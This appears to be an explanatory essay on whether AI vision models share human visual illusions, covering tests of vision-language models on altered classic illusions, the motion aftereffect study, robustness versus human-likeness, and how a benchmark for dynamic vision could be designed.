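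A larger test came in January 2026. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions. They changed each picture in ten graded steps so that, for example, two circles that were equal in the original now differed in size. They also made matching control pictures without the part that causes the illusion. A model scored only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"). Four of the models show the range of results:

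| | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Control, original | Control, changed | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |

The last column shows the change in accuracy on the illusions divided by the change on the controls. For GPT-5, the illusion score fell by 87.3 points and the control score by 44.3, a ratio of 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding vision, and a ratio near 1 as competition between the two.

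People looking at the original drawing say that the equal circles look different, but GPT-5 nearly always answered correctly that they were the same. It made errors on the changed drawings, where people can easily see the difference.

Memory of famous drawings can't explain all of this, since GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the changed controls. It may have had trouble seeing small differences, or generally tended to answer "same". GPT-5's accuracy on the controls also fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes became stronger, which is odd because bigger differences should be easier to see.

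Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score then rose by 64 points for the changed pictures and fell by 84 for the originals. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the model can detect the changes when it isn't relying on memory. But a model that simply switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce a similar pattern.

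Competitors in a public competition have since had to improve models' answers on seven types of illusion without retraining the models. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes one entry, which processed each picture before the model received it and used a prompt written for that type of illusion.

Sun and colleagues tested models from 2025, which newer ones have replaced, so the percentages may no longer be typical. Pairing each famous picture with an altered version is still the right way to test the newer models.

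### Same picture, different past

Like the static networks in the York study, γ-Net and the networks that clean up photographs can't show an aftereffect. Their illusions come from the picture and from what they learned in training.

PredNet could in principle show a motion aftereffect, because it carries information from one frame to the next. But its known illusions don't test for a lasting change. The Rotating Snakes input was 20 copies of a still image, and flash-lag should need only enough frames to show which way the bar is turning. Watanabe and colleagues trained their version on runs of 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second of video, so training did little to encourage an adaptation that builds up over several seconds. Flash-lag also makes a moving bar appear further along its path, while the motion aftereffect makes a still object appear shifted in the direction opposite to the earlier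 motion.

The York study tested one illusion on nine networks, and PredNet wasn't among them, so the result doesn't show that AI is immune to illusions. PredNet's successes are consistent with the York result, since a network can predict rotation in a still drawing without being changed by three seconds of drifting stripes.

A chatbot that accepts video could be worth testing, because the stripes can still be among its inputs when it answers a question about the final picture. A good test would be to ask for the bear's coordinates after leftward stripes and after rightward stripes, without mentioning illusions, and compare the answers. Asking whether the picture seems to drift would be a poor test, since the model has probably read about the waterfall illusion. Because the shift in people is small, the coordinate test would need many pictures and a model that can locate objects precisely.

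## Should machine vision be made to share human illusions?

Whether machine vision should share human illusions depends on what the machine is for. A model of the brain should show the motion aftereffect because the brain does, but a system that measures where things are should not. A system that has to predict what a person will see must account for the illusion, which a separate calculation can do without changing the measurement.

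### The case for sharing them

Kar's argument starts from the fact that right answers reveal little about how they were computed. If a person and a network both place a bear one degree right of centre, many computations could explain the match. A consistent error narrows the possibilities. People place the bear further left after watching stripes move right, so a network that never does so must compute position differently, however good its other scores are. In the Neuroscience News article, Kar says experiments like this reveal "the computations biological vision uses and AI still lacks", and that researchers can use them to build better systems.

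Yakubovskaya and colleagues add a reason to want those computations in a machine. They suggest that the shifts may be a sign that the visual system is keeping perception stable while its input changes rapidly, and that understanding this could provide a "blueprint" for artificial vision as robust as ours. If so, misplacing the bear is a minor drawback of a valuable ability. People who work with a machine also have to guess what it has detected, which is easier if its errors resemble their own.

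The argument has two gaps. First, different computations can produce the same error, since both PredNet and simple untrained motion detectors can produce the rotating snakes illusion. Second, a computation that is useful to a brain may not be useful to a machine. If adaptation exists mainly to make good use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates, a network that stores its responses as ordinary computer numbers has much less need for it.

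*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* gives two reasons for comparing networks with people, which are to build more robust AI and to build better models of human cognition. The same improvement would serve both goals in many tasks, but with the motion aftereffect, a change that makes a network a better model of people also makes its estimates of position less accurate.

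### A headset and its user

Suppose a headset tracks the objects around its user, and one of them is a cup 2 degrees to the right of centre. The user has just been watching things move right. Going by the York averages, the user will place the cup at about 1.8 degrees. After leftward motion, it would be about 2.13. (The third of a degree in the York results is the gap between these two. The error after either direction alone is roughly half that.) The headset could calculate

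expected judgement = measured position + b

where b is −0.20 after rightward motion, +0.13 after leftward motion and 0 otherwise. It would use the measured position to warn of a collision, and the expected judgement to interpret what the user does.

If the designers built the bias into the vision network instead, the headset would have only the figure of 1.8 degrees. The error would affect every function that uses the cup's position. The headset also couldn't detect the user's mistake, because its own estimate would contain the same one.

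Even the separate calculation would rarely matter. If the headset draws a ring around the cup, both fall on the same part of the retina and should shift together, so the ring will still look centred. The correction is more relevant when the user points at something. Suppose there are cups at 1.75 and 2.05 degrees, and the user clicks at 1.80 after rightward motion. The click is closer to the first cup, but the expected clicks are 1.55 for the first cup and 1.85 for the second, so the user more likely meant the second. The second is only slightly more likely, with odds of about 51 to 49 if clicks scatter around the expected position with a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees (an assumed figure).

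The same is true of driving. At 20 metres, an error of 0.2 degrees is about 7 centimetres. Drivers also mostly see the scene stream outwards from the road ahead, but the York group tested people only with sideways motion.

Other illusions matter more on the road. Yang and colleagues describe road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, which encourages them to slow down. A car that measures its speed from its wheels does not need this illusion, but it might need to predict that the human driver in front will brake. The survey argues that AI must interpret such cues the way people expect to work safely around them. A separate model of the human observer would meet that requirement.

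The survey's best example of an illusion worth building in is Mach bands, which exaggerate the contrast where light and dark areas meet. The survey argues that they help radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. The benefit to a network is less clear, because exaggerating the contrast adds no information to the pixel values. It might still make the boundaries easier to learn, but the survey doesn't test this.

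Like neuralization, a simple observer model covers only the conditions someone has measured. It also relies on averages over 44 people, which may not fit a particular user. A network that had the aftereffect for the same reasons as the brain might cope better with new conditions. This seems to be the best practical argument for building one. It could run alongside the system that measures positions, or one network could do both jobs using two decoders, much as Emonds and colleagues read two kinds of orientation from the same IT neurons.

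### Does being more human-like make a network more robust?

One could accept all this and still argue that networks that represent the world as people do will be more reliable in general. The best evidence comes from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with a set of judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures, and adjusted a large vision network to imitate these choices. They then used this network to label many more sets of three pictures, and trained other networks on the labels.

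The training changed which pictures the networks treated as similar. In one network, lizards had been close to plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and they moved closer to other animals. For comparisons between very different kinds of things, this network's agreement with people's majority choices rose from 36%, barely above chance, to 66%. (People agreed with one another 62% of the time.)

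The networks also became better at ordinary tasks. With only one labelled training example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved when the test pictures showed different subtypes of a category than the training pictures did. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

So human judgements can make a network more robust, but these judgements are about meaning. The majority's choice is the only standard for which of a lizard, a fern and a fish is the odd one out. An object's position in a picture, however, has a correct value, and people misjudge it after watching stripes. Training a network on their clicks would teach it the error, and nothing in the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues suggests that learning it would help with anything else.

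A network can also resemble people in some respects but not others. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats low-level perceptual judgements, uncertainty, generalisation and the features people rely on as separate aspects of human-likeness. Among six vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that those whose broad similarity judgements were closer to people's were also easier for people to interpret, while interpretability was unrelated to performance. The link between similarity and interpretability gives some support to the idea that people find human-like systems more intuitive, although six models is a small sample and this kind of similarity, too, is about meaning.

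Robustness doesn't guarantee that a classifier will categorize pictures as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist small image changes calculated to cause wrong answers. They searched an image generator's output for pictures on which the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", say, and another "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

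On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because anyone who sided with one classifier sided against the other. The scores therefore show only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate robustness and human-likeness separately.

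Kar's August comparison is more encouraging because the predictive world models that generalised well when appearance changed were also closest to IT cortex. But it didn't test illusions, and learning to predict video could have produced both results without either causing the other.

The evidence on illusions is older and comes from work on contours. Dormehl, writing for the technology site Digital Trends, describes researchers who turned a model of the brain circuits behind some illusions into a module for a neural network. With this module, the network did far better than the computer vision systems of the time at detecting and tracing contours. Correcting the tilt illusion in γ-Net, a later contour network, made its outlines worse. This is what one would expect if an illusion were a side effect of something useful. It supports keeping a useful computation even if it causes an illusion,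 but not training a network to have the illusion. Nobody has reported a similar trade-off for the motion aftereffect.

### What the news reports added

Neuroscience News called the result a "blind spot" and listed among its key facts that building AI to work "safely and intuitively alongside humans" requires training it on dynamic perceptual computations. The study measured where people clicked and what positions a decoder gave, so it didn't test this claim. Nobody used the networks to do a job, with or without a human partner, so the study has no data on accidents or misunderstandings. Giving a steady position for a stationary object would usually count as a safety feature.

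Some Russian coverage made other claims that the experiments don't support. The headline *Зрительная ошибка мозга оказалась полезной функцией, которой нет у ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) calls the brain's error a useful function that AI lacks. The York group thinks this may be true, but they didn't compare anyone's performance with and without the aftereffect. *Оптическая иллюзия выявила «слепое пятно» в системе компьютерного зрения* (Губайловский) reports that lacking illusions makes computer vision worse at processing moving images. Other work from Kar's laboratory shows that computer vision does have trouble with motion, but the aftereffect study provides no evidence that the missing illusion is the cause.

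The preprint is more careful, recommending training on "perceptually aligned tasks" to bring networks closer to the brain and offering the experiment as a new benchmark for models of dynamic vision.

### What a useful benchmark would contain

A benchmark built on this experiment would need to test both directions of motion and score accuracy separately. The table shows four hypothetical networks, the second of which has the same average shifts as the York participants.

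| | Typical error without stripes | Shift after rightward stripes | Shift after leftward stripes | Left-minus-right difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no aftereffect | 0.3° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Accurate, human-like aftereffect | 0.3° | −0.20° | +0.13° | 0.33° |
| Shifts left after any stripes | 0.3° | −0.20° | −0.20° | 0° |
| Poor at locating objects | 2.5° | −0.20° | +0.13° | 0.33° |

The third network would look as human-like as the second if the test used only rightward stripes, and the fourth would too if accuracy were not scored. Combining accuracy and human-likeness into one number would be a mistake, because an engineer choosing a measuring system wants the first network and a neuroscientist wants the second.

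The human-likeness score also needs some thought. An obvious choice is

score = 1 − |difference − 0.33| / 0.33

which gives 1 for a perfect match with people and 0 for a network with no aftereffect. SlowFast would score 0.06. The monkeys' IT cortex, with its difference of 0.84 degrees, would score −0.55, below AlexNet, which has no memory at all. A model of IT should therefore have the IT recordings as its target, and a model of human judgement should have the human clicks. Either way, the benchmark should report how far the object would really have to move to change the estimate by the same amount, since some decoders respond more strongly than others to the same movement.

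The human data used as the target should come from people whose gaze was recorded with an eye tracker, because the online experiment didn't track gaze. A network's view of the screen can't drift as a person's can, so if eye movements caused part of the 0.33 degrees, a network that correctly reproduced only the illusion would score too low. Researchers could use the recorded gaze to shift the network's input to match the image on the person's retina. The score should also account for differences between people, as Reznik and colleagues did by comparing each model with the agreement among participants.

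The organisers would have to publish the exact videos, including the speed of the stripes, and fix the choice of frames, the network layer and any rescaling of responses. These details are needed because SlowFast's result changed between the 2024 poster by Yakubovskaya and colleagues and the 2026 preprint, and nobody outside the laboratory can tell why.

They should also keep some conditions secret, such as upward stripes or a ten-second adapter. Otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by adding 0.13 degrees after leftward stripes and subtracting 0.20 after rightward ones.
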